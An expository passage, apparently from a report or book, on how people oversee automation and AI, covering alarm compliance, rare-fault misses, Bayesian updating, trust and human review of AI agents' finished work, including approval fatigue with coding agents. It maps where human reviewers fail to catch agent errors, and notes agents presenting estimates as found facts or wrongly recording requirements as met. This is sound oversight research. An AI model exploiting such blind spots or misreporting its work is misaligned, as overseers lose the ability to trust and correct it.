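The students who ignored alarms were mostly behaving rationally. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, and they had no way to check an alarm, so ignoring alarms that were usually false earned more points. It also left more time for the arithmetic. In a real plant, a missed defect might be far worse than a needless repair, so ignoring such alarms could be a serious mistake.

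The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared in a second experiment, in which 80 students could check each alarm against reliable data in about eight seconds. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of their alarms. Most checked almost every alarm, and so made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true. When 90% were true, many students complied without checking, and only 87% of decisions were right. They seemed more willing to accept a 10% risk of a needless repair than a 10% risk of a miss, although the penalties were equal. Because of the checking, students with mostly false alarms completed less arithmetic than those in the first experiment.

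In a third experiment, making the check take about 14 seconds changed little, but in a fourth, adding another task affected how people responded. Easy access to the evidence therefore seems to protect against the cry-wolf effect, though busy operators may not benefit as much.

Air traffic control offers some support from the field. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied warnings that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded late. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Controllers can see the traffic for themselves, so they may leave an alert unanswered because they have correctly judged it false.

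### Compliance and reliance

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. An operator's compliance should depend on how often there is a real problem when the alarm sounds, and their reliance on how often there is no problem when it is silent.

In the server example, suppose again that an ideal operator has a sensitivity of 2, that a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, and that the operator's evidence is independent of the alarm's. An alarm lowers the odds against a fault from 199:1 to about 10.5:1, so the operator should need much less evidence than usual and would catch 91% of the faults that the alarm flags. Silence raises the odds to almost 3,800:1, so the operator should need far more evidence than usual and would catch only about 5% of the faults that the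 alarm misses.

Together, the operator and the alarm catch about 86% of faults, compared with 44% for the operator alone, and make slightly fewer needless stops. The operator is useful for screening out false alarms but catches almost none of the faults the alarm misses. To catch more of those, the operator would have to judge cases without knowing whether the alarm had sounded, or treat misses as much more serious.

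In theory, false alarms should damage compliance and misses should damage reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Each steered a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. Some had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the others had one that erred on 32 of 80 trials, either always with false alarms or always with misses. The experimenters told them which kind of error to expect.

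As predicted, students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge more closely and steered worse, but still responded promptly when the alarm sounded, in 0.37 seconds on average, compared with 0.41 for those with the perfect alarm. False alarms made students depend less on the alarm both when it sounded and when it was silent. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, although their alarm never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge.

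These students would have done better with no alarm than with one prone to false alarms. Their sensitivity to failures was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for students whose alarm missed failures and 3.03 for those without an alarm. But the alarm prone to false alarms sounded on 72 trials and the one prone to misses on only eight, so the interruptions may have caused some of the harm. Failures also occurred on half the trials, far more often than most operators would see them.

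A later experiment removed some of these differences. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, either a red light signalled that the digit was there or a green light signalled that it wasn't, so the students always had a visible cue. After each image, they learned whether they had been right.

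Making the green light less accurate did not affect how readily the students followed the red one. But when the red light was right only 75% of the time, they ignored the green light, although it was still right 90% of the time. False alarms are often easier to notice than misses, which could explain Dixon's results, but here both were equally visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them less willing to relax.

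The students would also have done better by obeying the lights without looking at the images. With the more accurate lights, their sensitivity reached 2.39 in the final block, compared with 3.03 for the lights alone. They gave the lights too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias, and frequent feedback about the lights' errors may have encouraged this.

However, false alarms did not reduce reliance in Manzey's first experiment. The green light was right at least 86% of the time, and students almost never acted when it was on, no matter how many alarms were false. Once students could check the green light, they did so noticeably more often when its accuracy dropped from 98% to 93%. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* reports that research on trust also tends to favour false alarms over misses, and recommends that systems for catching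 pill-dispensing errors flag too much rather than too little. That may suit a pharmacist, who can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the pills. An operator who has to leave another urgent task to check each alarm may do better with an alarm that needs stronger evidence to sound, or with graded alarms that show how strong the evidence is.

### Why people miss rare faults

People change their criterion when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In a search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

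*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, with an average difference of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because effects tended to be larger in small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

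Telling people after each image whether they were right made the shift larger. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that no target was there, so people learn to expect none. Feedback that teaches an operator the true base rate can therefore increase misses. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the size of the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn the outcome.

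Even so, the low-prevalence effect occurs among professionals. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30% of cancers when cases were as rare as in ordinary screening, but 12% of the same cancers when the images came in a set with many more cases. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

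The formula recommends requiring more evidence for a rarer fault, and people may even do this too little. If Wolfe's participants made both kinds of error equally often when targets were common, their 7% miss rate implies a sensitivity of about 3. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would then miss roughly half the targets, whereas participants missed 30%. But in cancer screening or baggage checks, a miss does far more harm than a second look, so the ideal miss rate is much lower. People seem to adjust for how rare the target is without fully allowing for the harm a miss would do.

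A shift in criterion may not be deliberate, because the criterion is calculated from people's answers and several things can produce the same pattern of answers. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people responded more quickly when targets were rare, and that letting them correct their answers greatly reduced misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. A chance to correct answers can help operators who respond hastily, but it may not help those whose minds have wandered, because they may not realise that there is anything to correct.

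Particular kinds of fault can be much rarer than faults in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed results from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An operator who reliably catches a machine's usual mistakes may therefore miss many of its unusual ones.

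The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Planting test faults in an operator's work relies on the same idea. The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected if they changed the criterion but not the sensitivity.

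### Applying the theory to AI oversight

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using signal detection theory to analyse how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Experiments have since begun to measure how well people detect them.

In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1. Roughly a quarter of the assessments were wrong, so about 59% of the experts' objections would have been justified. If only one assessment in 200 were wrong and these rates stayed the same, about 2% of the objections would be justified. A manager could then start to ignore the reviewers, just as operators ignore an alarm that is usually false.

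The experts' objections also had little to do with whether they changed their own ratings of the videos. They revised 17% of their ratings where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong. The AI's correct assessments therefore did little to improve their ratings, though its mistakes also did little harm.

The reviewer's sensitivity depends partly on the machine. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study with about 800 volunteers, found that people's ability to spot a face-recognition system's false matches varied with the algorithm and its security setting. This may be because a strict system makes fewer false matches, but those that remain involve people who look very alike. If so, making a machine more accurate could leave its operator with errors that are both rarer and harder to spot.

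Adding reviewers does not necessarily help when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label examples for training AI systems. In one condition, where 10% of examples were positive, individuals missed 51.1% of the positives on average. Combining more people's judgements reduced errors in almost every other condition, but did not reduce misses in this one. If most people miss a case, a majority vote will miss it too, and a bigger group will miss it more consistently. Stopping an action whenever two out of nine reviewers object would catch more errors, but also raise more false alarms.

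The theory also distinguishes two ways a long, thorough-looking record of a machine's work might affect reviewers. Such a record might make errors harder to recognise, which would lower sensitivity, or give reviewers more to doubt, which would change the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers both possibilities for AI models acting as reviewers and concludes that long, thorough-looking records shift the criterion, though people may react differently. If a longer record makes reviewers readier to object, a test that counts only the errors they catch will make the record look helpful, because it ignores the correct work they reject.

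Before deciding whether an output is wrong, a reviewer has to decide whether to check it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines this choice in another experiment with an AI reviewer. Checking every line of a financial brief took nine lookups at a notional three minutes each, and an error that escaped was counted as ten hours lost. Full checking therefore saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes). The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, though not in the way the theory predicted. One lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48%, and all nine caught every one.

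Given those figures, fully checking briefs that are wrong one time in 200 isn't worth the time. If a missed error wasted 100 hours instead of ten, full checking would be worthwhile whenever more than 0.45% of briefs were wrong, which is just below the one in 200 (0.5%) assumed here.

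## How do operators change their minds as evidence comes in?

One odd output seldom shows whether a machine is faulty, so operators have to judge it over many cases. The more a case reveals, the more it should change their opinion, and Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives the amount. People usually change their opinions in the direction the rule requires, but often by the wrong amount.

### A worked case of Bayes' rule

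Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, gives a convenient form of the rule that uses odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

In a simple example, a machine answers yes-or-no questions. If it is sound, it gets 4% of them wrong, and if it is broken, it gets 40% wrong. Based on past experience, the chance that it is broken is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. An operator sees ten answers. They may find out which ones were wrong, or notice only when the machine disagrees with their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time.

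| What the operator sees | Chance if sound | Chance if broken | Multiplies the odds of "broken" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known error | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| A known correct answer | 96% | 60% | 0.625 |
| A disagreement | 22.4% | 44% | 1.96 |
| An agreement | 77.6% | 56% | 0.72 |

The operator and the machine disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If a sound machine is right 96% of the time and the operator 80%, the chance of disagreement is 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.20, or 22.4%. In most of those cases, the operator is wrong.

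Four known errors and six correct answers multiply the odds that the machine is broken by 10⁴ × 0.625⁶, or about 596. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 6:1, a probability of 86%. Four disagreements and six agreements multiply the odds by only about 2.1, raising the probability from 1% to about 2%.

An operator who sees only disagreements with the machine, and never learns the right answers, has good reason for self-doubt, but that self-doubt makes them slower to notice a broken machine. They would typically need about 40 cases before a broken machine became the more likely explanation, compared with about seven if they learned the right answers.

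The calculation assumes only two possible answers, so the operator and the machine agree when both are wrong. With many possible answers, two mistakes would rarely match, and agreement would be stronger evidence that the machine is sound. The calculation also assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. If both tend to err on the same cases, the operator will often see agreement where there was an error. Finally, it assumes that the machine's errors are independent of one another, but four errors on near-identical scans are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

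Related pieces of evidence can still count separately, though. Edwards gives the example of a country that cancels its soldiers' leave and recalls its diplomats. The two events tend to occur together because preparing for war causes both, but each still counts in full as evidence of war. The rule needs adjusting only when something other than the explanation being considered connects the pieces of evidence.

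### Updating too little, and sometimes too much

In one experiment that Edwards reports, 64 students each received 60 pieces of evidence and judged which of four explanations was right. Half played an intelligence officer working out how an enemy would attack, and the other half had to work out which of four urns some matchsticks came from. The students showed their opinions by distributing 100 metal washers among four pegs.

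By the tenth piece of evidence, 57 of the 64 students had put more washers on the correct peg than on any other. But they generally moved too few washers, both when the evidence supported an explanation and when it counted against it. One student who had reached 38% remarked "Getting mighty high!" when the rule gave 98%. Each of the first 20 pieces of evidence warranted a substantial change, yet 73% of the students left the washers untouched at least once.

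Psychologists use the term conservatism for people's tendency to revise their opinions less than the evidence warrants. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. After seeing four known errors in ten, an operator this conservative would put the chance that the machine is broken between 3.5% and 20%, instead of the correct 86%.

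Edwards thought the main cause was that people understand each piece of evidence but combine the pieces badly. A larger simulation supports this. Thirty-four trained students assessed the risk of war from radar, satellite and intelligence reports. One group judged only how strongly each report favoured war over peace, and a computer combined their ratings. The other groups updated their own overall odds as they read the reports. When the computer's odds reached 99 to 1 in favour of a war, the other groups' odds were typically between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1. The scenarios were invented and had no right answers, so we can't tell whether the computer's greater certainty was justified.

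*Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (Corner, Harris and Hahn, 2010) offers a more charitable explanation. In the classic experiments, people guessed which of two bags an experimenter was drawing coloured chips from. Experimenters often secretly chose the chips, so participants had reason to doubt that the draws were random. Corner and colleagues simulated someone who treats the experimenter as only partly reliable, and reproduced the main findings. Evidence from a doubtful source should change opinions less, and the same logic applies to the operator who sees only disagreements.

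Some of Edwards's students did think this way. One explained a cautious estimate by saying that "an enemy wouldn't display all that clear a picture of his movements". But the doubts would have to be large to explain such caution. Suppose that 60% of the chips in one bag are red and 40% in the other. To justify changing an estimate only as much after two chips as one chip should change it, a participant would have to believe that the experimenter misreported about a quarter of the draws. Scepticism may therefore explain part of the conservatism, but probably not all of it.

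People can also change their minds too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) reports that people revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence, in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that people mostly underreact when they infer the present state of something and mostly overreact when they forecast economic figures.

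Operators often have to detect when a machine has changed. Massey and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005) proposed that people in this position respond mainly to the signals they see, and too little to how noisy those signals are and how often the system changes. A later brain-imaging study, *Detecting Regime Shifts: Neurocomputational Substrates for Over- and Underreactions to Change*, found that people overreacted mostly when signals were noisy and change was unlikely, and underreacted when signals were precise and change was more likely. If this carries over to supervision, operators may overreact to a few disagreements when a machine has been stable for years, and underreact to confirmed errors when it has just had a major software update.

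### Holding on to a first diagnosis or a plan

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which independent evidence arrives makes no difference to the conclusion. Edwards tested whether people's judgements follow this rule by giving some students ten pieces of evidence for one explanation followed by ten for another, and giving others the same two sets in the opposite order. After all 20 pieces, 39 of the 64 students gave more weight to the early evidence, 17 gave more to the recent evidence and eight showed no bias.

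Fixation is a more extreme form of this. A fixated person keeps their first diagnosis and explains away whatever contradicts it. The anaesthetist who blamed a missing blood-pressure reading on the surgeon and then on the cuff came close to fixation, and the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 are a well-known example of it. Edwards's students were slow to change their minds but not fixated, since 63 of the 64 favoured the right explanation by the end.

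One way operators may become fixated is by never thinking of the real fault. In effect, they give it odds of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise those odds, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. They then use new evidence only to choose among wrong explanations. Edwards recommended always leaving room for "some other explanation" and checking whether the listed ones fit the facts well enough to rule it out.

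Operators can also keep following a plan after the conditions that justified it have changed, which researchers call plan continuation. In 1999 Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared weather radar data with the paths of airliners approaching Dallas. Pilots were more likely to fly through storms when they were close to the airport, running late or following another aircraft.

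Pilots can behave this way even when they judge the weather correctly. A pilot near the runway loses more by turning away than one who is an hour out, and so may accept more risk. Following an aircraft that has just had a smooth flight can also be sensible, but a storm can change within minutes. Safe outcomes may reinforce the habit, since the pilots in Dolan's account rated narrow escapes much like uneventful flights.

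### Physicians who could have discovered an AI system's error

Confirmation bias means favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. It can affect which evidence people see and how they interpret it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied both possibilities in two experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The researchers told the physicians that an AI system had classified the patients by their sensitivity to a new, unproven drug. Half the patients were labelled "high" and half "low". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

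In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked, and 70% of patients recovered with it compared with 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers used the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

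| | "High" patients given the drug | "Low" patients given the drug | Rating for "high" patients | Rating for "low" patients | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to "high" patients and concluded that it worked better for them. In the second, they also concluded that a useless drug was effective.

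The physicians' choices limited the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, they left on average only six or seven of the 30 "high" patients untreated, which gave them little to compare with the treated ones. But four or five of those typically would have recovered without the drug, which is hard to reconcile with it being highly effective. So a shortage of evidence can't fully explain the mistake.

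The ratings suggest another reason. They hardly differed between the two experiments, even though recovery without the drug rose from 20% to 70%. For "high" patients they were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how often treated patients got better and ignored the untreated ones. Some may even have thought that was what the question meant.

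In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of the system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable because the disease was unfamiliar, the physicians didn't know whether anyone had validated the system, and their training encourages them to follow established classifications. Someone with a strong prior belief in the labels could also reasonably expect some difference between the groups. These points are a fair defence of the physicians' treatment decisions, but a much weaker defence of rating a useless drug at 68 out of 100.

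The labels clearly caused the difference between the groups, since nothing else distinguished them. But the belief that the drug worked at all may have had little to do with AI. People often credit useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, and no physicians in these experiments worked without labels. In a real clinic, physicians would know each patient's history and might notice the error sooner.

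### How trust grows and falls

Operators also form a general attitude towards a machine. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), an influential review, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Operators can base this trust on what the machine has done so far, how it works, or what its designers intended it for.

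An operator's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be a poor guide to when to check its work. Suppose a power-grid assistant is right 99% of the time on ordinary days and 70% of the time when lines are out for maintenance. An operator who always expects it to be right about 95% of the time may be right on average, but will check too much on ordinary days and too little during maintenance. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in a machine's capability produce only small changes in trust.

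Much of the early research used a simulated pasteurisation plant. In one such study, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996) reported that trust began as faith and was only later based on the machine's dependability and predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the study with students and did not find that faith was the best predictor of trust. It is therefore doubtful that trust develops through fixed stages.

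John Lee and Moray used a similar plant in the early 1990s to study when people switch to manual control. Trust in the automatic controller fell after faults and recovered gradually, but trust alone did not determine whether people switched. They tended to use the controller when they trusted it more than themselves, and to take over when their self-confidence was higher. An operator can therefore keep using a machine they distrust if they have lost even more confidence in themselves. For example, a trial of AI advice on heart sounds found that participants' self-confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI.

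Trust can reasonably recover slowly after an error if a faulty machine would still be right most of the time, because each correct answer is then only weak evidence that the machine is sound. Manzey and colleagues found that after one early mistake, trust recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. This looks like an overreaction in the worked case, where a broken machine errs 40% of the time and about five correct answers cancel out one error. If a broken machine erred only 10% of the time, it would take about 14.

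Seeing the aid make a mistake affected participants' checking for longer than it affected their trust, so an operator's stated trust is an unreliable guide to how carefully they check. Participants who had seen the mistake went on to make 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't, and they did not check less as their trust returned. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the experiment, two of the 44 people who had seen an earlier failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

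### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

Some people stop relying on a machine after it makes an error. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster for tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

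In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people estimating things like a stranger's weight from a photograph relied more on advice they believed came from an algorithm than on advice they believed came from other people. They called this tendency algorithm appreciation. It was weaker when people chose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than other people did.

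The two findings are compatible because the participants had different experiences and alternatives. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, whereas many of Dietvorst's had. Appreciation is therefore more likely when a system is new, its errors are hard to see, and the operator has little expertise. Aversion is more likely after a visible error, especially if the operator can use their own judgement instead. Many operators can't stop using a machine, so they may show their aversion through extra checks or needless overrides.

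More recent evidence from professionals doesn't fit neatly under either label. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions, extra information about the patient, or both. The extra information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. The second mistake breaks one of the assumptions in the worked case. If a radiologist and an AI system both rely on the same misleading shadow in an X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

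Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told Radiology Today in 2025 that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes dismiss its correct findings. A hospital that measured only its radiologists' average reliance on AI could miss both problems, because the two errors would partly cancel out.

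## How well do people check the finished work of AI agents?

In recent experiments, people reviewing the work of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, missed about half of the errors or more, often while feeling confident. A radiologist who doubts an AI system's finding can look at the scan again, but someone reviewing an agent's work may have nothing as easy to check. The agent may have written hundreds of lines of code or searched dozens of web pages, and the reviewer sees a result that looks finished.

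### What changes when the work is already done

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a large technology firm used an agent that works through a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three arrived at the right answer.

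The students in Skitka's experiment could check their aid by glancing at a gauge that was always right. These users had no such gauge, so to check the youth price they had to look it up themselves, which was the job they had given the agent. The error was also hard to spot, because an estimated price looks just like a real one. It was unclear which price was correct, because the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the users who noticed the estimate disagreed about which one to use.

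People who review finished work don't need to keep watch for hours or take over within seconds, and they can run tests or ask a colleague. But the amount to review is growing quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a length of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that errors in the estimates of human working time could make the task lengths too high or too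 low by a factor of 2.3.

Nobody can retrace 27 hours of work in a ten-minute review, and by definition models fail about half the time on tasks of that length.

### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

The most detailed evidence about reviewers comes from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people who knew Python. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, test it on their own examples or question the agent. Before submitting the code, participants had to make it pass automatic checks, which, according to the instructions, covered only basic functions.

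The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. The remaining two had a silent defect: the code was wrong but passed the checks. In one of these, a program meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

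Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got.

| Stage of the review | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
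| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind.

Few people accepted the code just because it had passed. Reviewers most often went wrong at the next stage, where many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, participants had the evidence on their screens but did not recognise what it meant, like the people in Manzey's experiments who opened the right readings but did not absorb the information.

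Programming knowledge seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The type of defect mattered even more, with success ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers miss in ordinary work.

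### Feeling thorough and finding the defect

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not have used it to decide which work to check again.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative, averaging 4.14 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own tasks, because someone who usually answers 4 is not necessarily more careful than someone who usually answers 3.

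The clearest difference between the two outcomes was time on task. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Keystrokes may therefore be a poor measure of a reviewer's effort.

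These differences do not show that five more minutes would have revealed the missed defects. Fixing a defect takes time, so people probably spent some of the extra minutes after finding it. Finding a defect may also make people feel in hindsight that they were thorough.

A visible failure might make reviewers more careful, but the evidence is limited. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11 (9%). This difference would fit the earlier finding that trust recovers as a machine works correctly. However, the 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more fix would have doubled the rate. Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects both before and after a visible failure, so seeing one did not improve their checking overall.

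Feedback on their own reviews may have helped more. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They went beyond the required checks about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed the real risks. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from suspicion. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap". Few reviewers get such prompt and complete feedback at work.

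### Showing reviewers the agent's steps

Many agents display a record of what they did so users can follow their work. The users in the aquarium task had such a record, with text and screenshots, but many found it long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of summary with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written account with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements, along with the assumptions the agent had made.

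People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the checklist, which also took them the longest. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks, rather than the designs, may explain the differences. When people explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A reasonable approach is only weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong number.

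The team then built the checklist into the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
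| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Going by the reported averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary display. The new display did not help them catch more errors, but it made them more confident about those they missed. The study had so few participants that even the time saving is uncertain, and it could have missed a modest benefit or harm to accuracy.

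The ticks on the checklist may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick.

### How developers decide what to check

Experienced developers have their own ways of coping when agents produce more work than they can read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The findings rely on the developers' own accounts, which may differ from what they do.

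How closely developers checked an agent's code depended largely on what the code was for. One developer approved "every single line" of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration prototype. Few developers watched agents work. The developers preferred to agree a plan in advance, divide the job into small pieces and review each result. If they asked for a correction, they had to review the code again, since the agent might have changed something else.

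When reviewing results, they used four rules of thumb:

- If the agent's plan is sound, assume that the agent followed it.
- If the code passes its tests, treat it as correct.
- Skim the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- In an unfamiliar area, trust the agent.

The experiments give reasons to doubt all four rules. Participants in the aquarium study and its successors accepted wrong answers because the plan seemed reasonable, and every silent defect in Dissanayake's experiment passed the required checks. Skimming can catch an obviously missing file but not a plausible wrong price. The last rule is the most worrying because it leads reviewers to check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer compared two agents' answers to the same request and trusted them more when they agreed. This comparison helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

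The rule about tests is the easiest to improve. Some of the developers said it is only as reliable as the tests, and one argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code. Reviewers would then put their effort into deciding what could go wrong, the step where most of the failed reviews in Dissanayake's experiment went wrong.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents also ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. These requests let a user prevent harmful actions, but a user can get hundreds of them in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point at which "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

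The best measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

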